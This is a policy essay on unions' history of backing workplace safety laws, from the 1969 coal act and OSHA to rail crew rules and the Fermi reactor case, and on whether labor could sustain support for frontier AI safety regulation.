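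## When unions backed safety laws and kept them in force

The unions in those disputes were mostly bargaining over who would bear the cost of a new machine. Unions have also helped pass safety laws and have defended some of them for more than fifty years. One of the strictest covers coal mining, and miners had to defy their union's leaders to get it.

### Coal miners against their own leaders

Miners who breathe coal dust for years can develop black lung, an incurable disease that scars the lungs. From 1942 to 1968, miners asked the United Mine Workers of America (UMWA) to get the disease recognized, and union officials ignored them, according to *West Virginia since 1945* in e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia. Explosions were also killing miners. After one killed 119 in West Frankfort, Illinois, in 1951, Congress passed a bill so full of loopholes that President Truman denounced its shortcomings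 while signing it. e-WV attributes the loopholes to lobbying by coal companies.

Union leaders had a financial reason to avoid a fight. Companies paid a royalty on each ton of coal into the union's health and pension fund, so any rule that slowed production would also cut the fund's income.

In November 1968 an explosion at a Consolidation Coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. Powell's *Against UMWA Wishes, Raleigh Co. Miners Protest to Have Black Lung Recognized* describes the union's president, Tony Boyle, as seeming to side with the company. On February 18, 1969, 282 miners in Raleigh County walked out to demand compensation for black lung. Powell notes that the strike went directly against the union's wishes. The Zinn Education Project's *Beginning of Wildcat “Black Lung” Strikes* reports that by early March an estimated 45,000 miners were on strike, and others in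 Ohio and Pennsylvania had walked out in support.

West Virginia made black lung a compensable disease that year, and Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act in December. The act limited dust and paid benefits to miners with black lung. It also required four federal inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines, and let inspectors shut mines down, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*.

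Joseph Yablonski, who had run against Boyle for the union's presidency, was murdered with his wife and daughter the day after President Nixon signed the act. A court later convicted Boyle of ordering the killings. In 1972 the members replaced their leaders, electing as president Arnold Miller, a miner with black lung who had helped lead the strike movement.

Coal mine deaths fell from 311 in 1968 to 133 in 1980, even though the number of miners nearly doubled. With that many more miners at work, the act clearly hadn't destroyed the industry. It was only part of the reason deaths fell, because companies were also moving to surface mining, which is safer.

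### The Occupational Safety and Health Act

Most other workers still had no comparable federal protection. President Johnson had proposed a general safety law in 1968, but Congress didn't pass it. The Steelworkers and the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW) lobbied hard for another attempt, and Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in December 1970. The historian Bryant Simon writes that I. W. Abel, the Steelworkers' president, compared the act to the 1935 law that protects the right to organize.

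The act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets standards, inspects workplaces and fines employers. Workers can ask for an inspection without the employer learning their names. They can also have a representative accompany the inspector and take part in the hearings that follow. Employers won some limits on the agency's power. An OSHA inspector who finds an immediate danger has to ask a judge to stop the work, while a mine inspector can order miners out.

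OCAW, whose members handled toxic chemicals, used these rights almost immediately. It complained about mercury at an Allied Chemical plant in Moundsville, West Virginia, and in May 1971 OSHA fined the company $1,000 in the agency's first citation. In 1973 the union struck Shell for about four months, largely to win joint safety committees and access to health data. Environmental groups backed the strike. The dissertation *They Reach an Audience We Do Not* argues that unions and environmental organizations cooperated like this from 1970 to 1985, contrary to their reputation as enemies.

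Unions protected the act better than they protected individual rules. In 1980 they helped stop a Senate bill that would have exempted most workplaces from routine inspections. That year the Supreme Court struck down a tighter limit on benzene, which causes leukemia, because OSHA hadn't shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. OSHA didn't restore the tighter limit until 1987. OSHA issued a rule on repetitive strain injuries in November 2000, after a decade of union pressure, and Congress repealed it four months later.

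The benzene ruling required OSHA to prove a significant risk before regulating. OSHA struggled to do this for low levels of benzene, even though scientists had data on people who had breathed it at high levels. An AI regulator held to the same standard would have a harder job, because some of the disasters it wants to prevent have never happened.

### What unions add to enforcement

Federal and state OSHA inspectors can visit few workplaces, about 9 in every 1,000 in 2014, so enforcement depends a good deal on workers who know their rights and are willing to complain.

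*Enforcing OSHA* (Weil 1991) tested whether unions help enforce safety law by combining inspection records with business census data for manufacturing plants in 1985. Union plants were much more likely than non-union plants to be inspected and to have a worker accompany the inspector, and they received far more citations and much larger penalties. But dangerous plants may attract both unions and inspectors, and a comparison from a single year can't separate that from the effect of the union.

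Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (2020), dealt with this problem by comparing workplaces where a union barely won its election with workplaces where it barely lost. A plant where 52% voted for the union is probably much like one where 48% did, except that it gets a union. The researchers linked 31,052 workplaces that held elections between 1985 and 2009 to OSHA's records through 2011.

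| Outcome | Effect of a narrow union win | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 7.2 more a year per 1,000 workplaces, about a quarter of the sample's average | Good |
| Union representative accompanies the inspector | About 27 percentage points more likely when there is an inspection | Very strong, though the size involves some scaling |
| Violations cited | 2.2 more a year per 100 workplaces | Good |
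| Penalties | $139 more a year per workplace | Weaker |
| Injuries | No clear effect | Poor, because OSHA's records miss most injuries |

Nearly all the extra inspections came from complaints rather than OSHA's own schedule. Inspectors were as likely to find a violation as before, which suggests that unions weren't filing many baseless complaints. The study's main weakness is that unions won a suspiciously large share of the closest elections, perhaps because lawyers fought over individual ballots. Sojourner and Yang therefore also controlled for each workplace's record before the vote, and got similar results when they dropped the closest elections. An established union may have a larger effect than the study found, since only about half of the unions that win an election sign a first contract.

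Legal rights seem to do much less without a union. In 1991 Oregon began requiring employers to set up joint safety committees. Weil (1999), in *Are Mandated Health and Safety Committees Substitutes for or Supplements to Labor Unions?*, compared inspection records for the two years before and after and found that enforcement rose considerably in union workplaces but barely at all in non-union ones.

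There is less evidence that the extra enforcement makes people safer. Sojourner and Yang cite a 2018 study with better accident data that also found no effect from narrow union wins. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report that inspections with penalties reduced injuries mainly at small workplaces, especially non-union ones with fewer than 100 workers, and had no effect at workplaces with more than 250. Weil's *Assessing OSHA Performance* found that frequent inspections of construction firms from 1987 to 1993 only modestly improved compliance. The rules inspectors cited most often also weren't the ones aimed at the main causes of death.

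The results are better in coal, where inspections are much more frequent. Alison Morantz's 2013 study found that union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and at least 29% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines. Union construction sites also look safer. In 2019, inspectors were 19% less likely to cite a union site than a non-union one, according to Safety+Health's *Report links construction unions to safer worksites*. Neither comparison can fully rule out other differences between union and non-union employers.

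### Two people on a train

Freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. Some railroads now want one. A rule against one-person crews protects the conductor's job, and the unions say it also protects towns along the track.

The safety case for two-person crews got much stronger in July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fire killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed requiring them in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, under President Trump, saying its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to block state crew laws. The rail union SMART sued, and a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021.

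The FRA tried again under President Biden and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favor. Its 2024 rule requires at least two people on most trains. A large railroad that wants to run one-person trains has to show that doing so would be "as safe or safer". Smaller railroads can often run them after notifying the agency, if they don't carry hazardous materials.

Six railroads and two trade groups sued, arguing that the rule wasn't necessary for safety and that the FRA had ignored their labor costs. On August 11, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit rejected every argument by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. SMART had joined the case to defend the rule. The second Trump administration defended the rule too, and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers gave the administration "full credit" for the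 victory. Railroads can still apply for exceptions, and in April the FRA asked for comments on a request from First Coast Railroad.

The evidence on safety is still thin. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that no substantial data show a need for two-person crews. The main change between 2019 and 2024 was in who had to prove their case. In 2019 the FRA wanted proof that one-person crews were dangerous, and now a large railroad has to prove that they are safe. The Colorado truck bill, by contrast, gave companies no way to earn an exception. Frontier safety rules could follow the railroad rule and make a developer show that a model is safe before releasing it.

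The unions' position on preemption also depended on what they got in return. In 2019, SMART fought an attempt to override state crew laws without setting a federal minimum. It defended the 2024 rule, which is also meant to override state laws but guarantees a second crew job on most trains.

### The auto workers and the Fermi reactor

The nearest precedent for frontier AI is the Enrico Fermi nuclear plant. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build it on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. Its reactor was a fast breeder, meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it used, and engineers had little experience with the design. The core of a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the year before.

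The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In June its safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC at first refused to publish the report, although an official had given the company a copy. In August it issued a permit to build the reactor but not to run it.

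Three AFL-CIO unions, representing auto, electrical and paper workers, asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, give several reasons. Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), talked about the safety of everyone in the area. The unions also wanted public rather than private nuclear power, and an election was approaching. According to a memo to Reuther, the case would show that the AEC's chairman was ready to relax safety to prove that private companies could build reactors. Southern (2014), in *Changing Nature*, disputes the view that safety was only a smokescreen and treats the suit as an early environmental protest. The safety and political motives were probably both real. Reuther said the unions would support the reactor if it proved safe, and they supported nuclear power throughout.

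The 1957 hearing lasted seven months. The unions needed expert witnesses, but nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or advised it, and the AEC warned its consultants that testifying voluntarily might be a crime. No nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. The unions also asked for 73 secret documents, and the AEC released all or part of 58. Their lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, relied on questioning the AEC's safety advisers, who stood by their report.

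The unions' best argument was that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the pressure to let it run would be irresistible, so the AEC should decide whether it was safe before construction. The commissioners called this "quite absurd" because the company knew it might never get an operating license. The same argument applies to AI, since a company that has spent billions training a model has a strong reason to release it. SB 1047 originally dealt with this by applying its safety test before training.

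In 1960 an appeals court agreed with the unions and, according to the law review note *Atomic Energy Law*, required the same safety finding for construction as for operation. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on June 12, 1961, by seven votes to two. Five years later part of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt and the containment held, so the accident gave both sides some support.

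The unions won more in Congress than in court. In 1957 Reuther and Sigal persuaded a congressional committee to refuse to fund the AEC's contract with the company, and Congress made the AEC open up its licensing process.

No construction union joined the suit. There is little evidence of what the building trades thought of this reactor, but by the 1970s they were among the industry's strongest supporters. Southern Exposure's *Anti-Union, Pro-Nuke Contractors* estimated in 1979 that construction crews could earn as much as $400 million from one large reactor. The Michigan State AFL-CIO (1971) wrote to a congressman that it was "in full accord" with a new nuclear plant at Midland.

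The national AFL-CIO was officially pro-nuclear, but as many as 42% of union members or their relatives opposed new plants, according to *Labor and nuclear power*. It describes the Mine Workers and Teamsters as opponents and the auto workers as ambivalent. The UAW had pursued the Fermi case for five years but did not become a lasting force for reactor safety.

### Three conditions, and how frontier AI compares

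Three conditions help explain why unions kept supporting the coal, OSHA and rail rules. Their members faced the danger, the law gave the union a role, and the industry survived. These conditions make union support likely but don't guarantee that a rule will last, since the repetitive strain rule met all three and lasted four months.

**Members bore the risk themselves.** Miners with black lung knew why the dust limit mattered, and they kept caring after the newspapers lost interest. Even their concern didn't move Boyle, so members also needed a way to push their leaders or replace them. The Fermi reactor threatened union members as residents, along with everyone else near Detroit and Toledo. This shared risk led to a serious lawsuit but not to a lasting commitment.

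The risks of frontier AI resemble those at Fermi much more than those at Farmington. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, truck drivers would be in no more danger than bankers. A large cyberattack, which hospital and power plant workers might feel first, is about as close as frontier AI comes to an ordinary workplace hazard. An AI disaster could change unions' priorities, as Farmington did. But the miners who struck in 1969 went back underground every day, and an AI disaster might not leave a group of workers who still faced the danger at work.

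**The law gave unions a role in enforcement.** A union steward who can call an inspector and walk around the plant has a reason to learn the rules and defend them. Railroad unions can comment on each large railroad's request for a smaller crew. Frontier safety laws have so far given unions no similar role. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but few of them have a union, and Oregon's experience suggests they will therefore use their rights less.

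Legislators could give unions a role from outside the company. The auto workers had no members running the Fermi reactor, but federal law let them demand a hearing because the reactor threatened people who lived nearby. A frontier law could let outside organizations request an investigation or challenge a developer's safety plan. These organizations would have the same trouble finding independent experts and seeing confidential documents, so the law would need to help them do both.

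**The industries survived the safety rules.** Coal companies hired more miners in the decade after the 1969 act, and railroads still run freight trains with two people on board. Reuther promised to support nuclear power if it was safe, which made it easier for unions that wanted the jobs to tolerate the lawsuit.

Testing and incident reporting would meet this condition easily, but a long pause might not. Even so, teachers and call center workers would lose little from such a pause. The Fermi unions were in a similar position, since few of their members' jobs depended on the reactor.

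## Whether labor could be a stable constituency for frontier safety rules

A stable constituency is an organized group that keeps backing a kind of rule after the news fades, when its members' jobs are at stake, and through both passage and enforcement. Several unions have endorsed state frontier safety laws, and the president of the AFT has called for a pause. The unions gave up little by taking these steps, so they are weak evidence of what unions would do in a harder fight.

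### What unions could bring

Unions can reach voters in both parties. In August 2026, 71% of Americans approved of labor unions, up from 68% a year earlier (Gallup, 2026). Among Republicans, 52% approved (Economic Policy Institute, 2026). *AFL-CIO: "This blue wave is union-made"* (Gruenberg, 2026) reports exit polls in which union households favored Democrats by 21 points in November, so roughly four in ten of those voters still chose Republicans. Union money is much more partisan. The Commonwealth Foundation (2025), a critic of public-sector unions, calculates that 95.8% of what the four largest of these unions gave directly to candidates went to Democrats. A Republican senator may therefore listen to union members at home but have little reason to trust their leaders.

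The AFL-CIO also argues that voters trust unions on AI, citing a poll that David Binder Research conducted in mid-April 2026. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling* describes the respondents as working people, but People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that they were 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members. The stated margin of error, 2.9 points, is that of a simple random sample of the same size, so the true margin is probably a little larger.

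On AI's threat to jobs, 38% of voters rated unions positively and 12% negatively. By comparison, 17% rated Democrats positively, 10% Republicans and 6% employers, but about half of voters had no firm view of unions.

The most popular proposal, with 95% support, was to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on issues affecting individual workers and their employment. The proposal closest to frontier oversight, to "ensure workers have a say in how technology is designed and developed", had 85% support. None of the results the AFL-CIO highlighted concerns testing models, reporting incidents or pausing training. Voters' trust in unions on layoffs may not extend to issues such as biological weapons.

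The pollsters also asked mostly about protections without mentioning any drawbacks. The *2025 National Survey on Unions* (Spencer, 2025), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reported that voters like unions in general but doubt many of their specific proposals. The Chamber had as much interest in that result as the AFL-CIO had in the result of its own poll.

Unions can also choose to explain a subject to their members. In early 2025 YouGov surveyed 3,000 union members and non-union workers for the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *The Varied Voice of Labor* (2025). Members who knew about the Biden administration's labor policies were more likely to have voted for Kamala Harris, and those who didn't know were mostly in unions that hadn't discussed federal policy with them. Committed Democrats may have paid more attention, so the survey doesn't prove that union messages changed votes.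 But members whose union never mentions frontier AI are unlikely to hear at work about incident reporting.

No AI safety group has a political operation comparable to the AFL-CIO's. The federation planned to put 50,000 "election protectors" in the field for the midterms (Gruenberg, *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles*, 2026), and it counted a record 639 union members elected to public office (Common Dreams, *'Blue Wave Was Union-Made'*, 2026).

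Union members also have a reason to keep caring about AI. Seven in ten Americans expect it to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Concern about job losses is a reason to support workplace rules and perhaps a pause, but not audits.

### Political money in the 2026 midterms

Much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give to candidates. They spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The total covers two opposing networks. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

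| Who | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI super PACs on both sides | $79 million spent | 2026 midterms | 68 seats in Congress |
| Leading the Future network | $80.8 million raised, $37.6 million spent | 2026 midterms | Federal races |
| 17 AI-related committees | Over $237 million raised | To June 2026 | Federal and state politics |
| Four largest public-sector unions | Over $915 million spent | 2023–24 | Politics and ideological causes at all levels |

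The second row comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and the third from *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), a count by the campaign group Tech Oversight. The last is from the Commonwealth Foundation's *Government Unions Spent $915 Million on Politics in 2024* (2025). An exact comparison isn't possible yet because unions won't finish reporting their 2026 spending until 2027. The union figure is also much broader than the others because it includes state politics and causes unrelated to elections.

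Unions probably still spend more than AI companies, but they spread the money across many subjects. If the four public-sector unions put 1% of that $915 million into frontier safety, they would have about $9 million for it. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million in one primary opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

Public First spent about $15 million to help Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little from the result. The super PACs then mostly avoided close races. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. State politics may be a better target. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), Meta put $45 million into a committee that fights state AI bills and $65 million into two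 other committees.

### Why union support might not last

Because so few private-sector workers have a union, a labor campaign for frontier rules would depend heavily on teachers and other public employees. Five states, including California and Illinois, accounted for nearly two-thirds of state-level political spending by these workers' four big unions in 2023–24. This concentration matters less for frontier rules than for most causes, because there are few developers and one large state can regulate them all. California and Illinois have already passed frontier laws.

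Construction unions have the strongest reason to leave a campaign for frontier safety rules. Data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction, Mills Rodrigo reports.

Other unions may have more urgent demands. After the midterms, Labor Notes' *Labor Mobilized for 'Many vs. Mighty' Midterms* (2026) reported that the United Electrical Workers wanted a $25 minimum wage, Medicare for All and easier union recognition from the new Congress, and that the nurses wanted an end to health care cuts. AI was not among the demands. The AFT's Randi Weingarten listed schools, wages, health care and democracy in a post-election statement quoted by Gruenberg, less than four weeks before she called for a pause. AI had dominated much of the AFL-CIO's June convention, as Axios reported, but speakers mostly attacked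 surveillance, digital replicas and other uses of AI.

Union leaders also change. Weingarten's current term as AFT president ends in 2028, while President Trump can veto federal bills until January 2029. Even with Democrats in control of both houses from January 2027, most bills will need some Republican votes in the Senate. If Congress can't pass a strong frontier law before Trump leaves office, the AFT may have a different president by the time it can.

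The AI industry's money is a smaller problem for teachers' unions than for construction unions. The AFT toughened its demands after taking grants from AI companies, and it could replace that money, while a construction local can't easily replace the work that fills half its members' hours.

### Pension funds and AI companies

Many union members have a financial interest in AI companies through their pensions. Pension funds usually own shares in hundreds of companies, including the chipmakers and cloud providers that have gained most from the AI boom. These pension funds may also lend to data center developers or invest in private funds that do.

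On September 15, 2026, Weingarten asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to immediately investigate the AI sector's fast, debt-financed expansion. Bessent chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system. The AFT (2026) described the danger to its members' retirement security as existential. AFT members who serve as pension trustees oversee funds with more than $4 trillion in total.

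If those funds had 18% of their money in AI-related shares and the shares fell 40%, the funds would lose about 7% of their value, or nearly $290 billion. Most teachers' pensions promise a fixed benefit, so the loss wouldn't immediately cut anyone's monthly check. But state and local governments would have to pay more into the funds, which would leave less for salaries and hiring. Members with individual retirement accounts would bear their losses directly.

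Others shared Weingarten's worry. According to NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report Warning About the Dangers*, an unpublished Treasury draft compares parts of the AI market to the dot-com bubble. A Senate bill, the AI Bubble Transparency Act, would make banks, insurers and other financial institutions report their exposure to AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The pension risk gives unions a reason to support financial disclosure, but its effect on their support for frontier rules is mixed. A pause could cause the fall in share prices that Weingarten fears. Modest safety rules are easier to justify to a diversified fund. If a $100 billion fund had $18 billion in AI companies and safety rules cut their value by 2%, it would lose $360 million. It would still come out ahead if the rules prevented cyberattacks and other disasters that would have cost its other holdings an average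 of 0.5%, or $410 million. Trustees must invest for their members' benefit, so they need a financial argument like this one to support a safety rule.

### Which frontier rules affect construction work

Most frontier safety rules would hardly affect construction work, and one kind could add to it.

| Rule | Likely effect on construction work | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | None | Regulators halting all work after an incident |
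| Outside audits | Almost none | A ban on training until an auditor approves |
| Security rules | Slightly more work, such as secure rooms and separate networks | Standards so strict that companies build abroad |
| Liability for disasters | Small and uncertain | Damages or insurance costs high enough to scare off lenders |
| Deployment licenses | Small if decisions are quick | Long delays, which postpone the revenue that pays for data centers |
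| Pause on training larger models | Large, at least at first | Fast growth in the use of existing models |
| Cap on computing power | Small for a limit on each training run, very large for a limit on total capacity | The level of the cap |

The effect of a pause depends on how computing is split between training models and running finished ones. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that running models would take about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025. The split may be different at frontier developers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. Most of that paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models, so a cap on the size of each run might directly affect only a small part of the total.

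Suppose a company has 60 units of computing, 20 for training and 40 for running models. It plans to grow by half in a year, to 30 and 60, so it orders 30 new units. A pause then stops half of the planned training. The company now needs 15 units for training and 60 for running models, or 75 in all, so it orders only 15. The pause cuts the company's planned computing by a sixth but construction by half, because builders work only on what the company adds.

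The effect would shrink if use of existing models kept growing. If use grew another 50% the next year, the company would order 30 units, compared with 45 without the pause. But customers might use a model less if it stopped improving, and construction would then stay low. A construction union would be right to treat a pause as a serious threat even though most computing doesn't go to training.

### Four unions and three packages

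Suppose a federation has four unions, representing electricians, teachers, office workers and truck drivers. Any of them can block a proposal that would leave its members worse off than they would be with no law. The AFL-CIO gives its unions no such formal veto, but its habit of deferring to unions with jobs at stake can work like one. The figures below are invented and show what each package is worth to each union's members, in millions of dollars a year. The pause would cost the electricians $100 million in wages, and guaranteed construction work elsewhere would replace $60 million of that.

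| Union | Audits alone | Audits with workplace rules | Pause with guaranteed construction work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 0 | +1 | −40 |
| Teachers | +2 | +6 | +10 |
| Office workers | +1 | +30 | +60 |
| Truck drivers | +1 | +20 | +20 |
| Total | +4 | +57 | +50 |

No union would block a rule that only requires audits, because none would lose from it. But if a serious lobbying campaign costs a union $5 million, no union would gain enough from audits alone to run one. The unions' support for California's SB 53 looks a lot like this. No union would block audits combined with workplace rules either, and three unions would gain enough to campaign for them. A pause would fail because the electricians would block it.

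A side payment could change the electricians' minds. If the other three unions gave up half their gains from the pause, the electricians would receive $45 million and come out $5 million ahead, so all four unions would do better than with no law. But the truck drivers would keep only $10 million, half of what they would get from audits with workplace rules, so they would hold out for that package instead. Dividing the money differently can't solve this. The pause is worth $50 million in total and the workplace package $57 million, so at least one union must do worse under the pause.

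Congress could solve this with outside money. If it raised the guaranteed construction work from $60 million to $102 million, the electricians would gain $2 million and the other unions would keep their full gains. Every union would then do at least as well under the pause as under the workplace package.

The electricians also have to believe the promise. If they saw an even chance that a later Congress would cancel the work, the $102 million would be worth $51 million to them, and they would block the pause again. Construction unions have recent reasons for doubt, since NABTU's president has complained of canceled projects and withheld federal funds. Congress could put the money into a fund before the pause began, much as West Coast shipping companies financed a fund for dockworkers in 1960.

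### Designs that could hold a coalition

Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest way to give unions a role. A law with broader protection than SB 53 could cover everyone who works for a developer or its contractors, including electricians and technicians in its data centers, and let a union file a complaint for them. An electrician may well notice an unlocked server room or equipment that shouldn't be there, though they are unlikely to know whether a model can help make a weapon.

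A union seat on an oversight body would be more ambitious. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) principles, the AFL-CIO already asks for workers' input into AI research and development. A seat would give unions a role in enforcement. Having such a role helped sustain their support for the coal, OSHA and rail rules, and it is easier to write into a frontier law than a shared danger at work.

But a single labor member might come from a construction union and vote mainly with data center jobs in mind. A rule against conflicts of interest would help, but a strict one would exclude unions that take money from AI companies, including the AFT and NABTU, two of the most active unions on AI. A more practical rule would require members to disclose the money and sit out decisions about the companies that pay it. Like the unions in the Fermi case, the labor member would also need experts and access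 to confidential documents.

Two other designs use interests that unions already have. Legislators could require union wages and apprentices on security upgrades, so that construction unions would benefit from at least one frontier rule. Pension trustees could ask the companies they invest in to publish audits and report incidents. They can keep doing this after a union elects a new president, although a fund with a small stake has limited influence.

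### Whether labor's demands would drive away other allies

Adding labor's demands to a safety bill could lose it support from business and Republicans. In California, SB 53 received seven no votes across both houses in 2025, while SB 947, a bill to limit automated firing, received 24 the next year. SB 947 still passed easily, so a combined bill might pass there too. In the U.S. Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, losing a few Republicans could defeat it. Critics of AI on the right, such as Senator Josh Hawley, might accept job protections, but many other Republicans would see them as a favor to unions that fund Democrats.

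Safety groups could also lose funding if they support laws against replacing workers with AI. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) shows how much the pro-safeguards side now has to spend. Anthropic, an important backer of that side, sells AI agents that do office work, so it may accept audits more readily than a law that stops its customers from replacing staff.

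Unions endorsed the bills that safety groups got passed without labor's demands, but put little effort into them. That level of support may be enough to pass incident reporting rules, which few legislators oppose, but probably not stricter rules that AI companies would spend heavily to defeat.

Separate bills would avoid much of the problem. Safety groups could lobby for a limit on automated firing while unions lobbied for audits, and a legislator could vote for either bill alone. But whichever side won first would have less reason to keep working for what the other wanted. Legislative leaders could reduce that risk by scheduling both votes in the same week.
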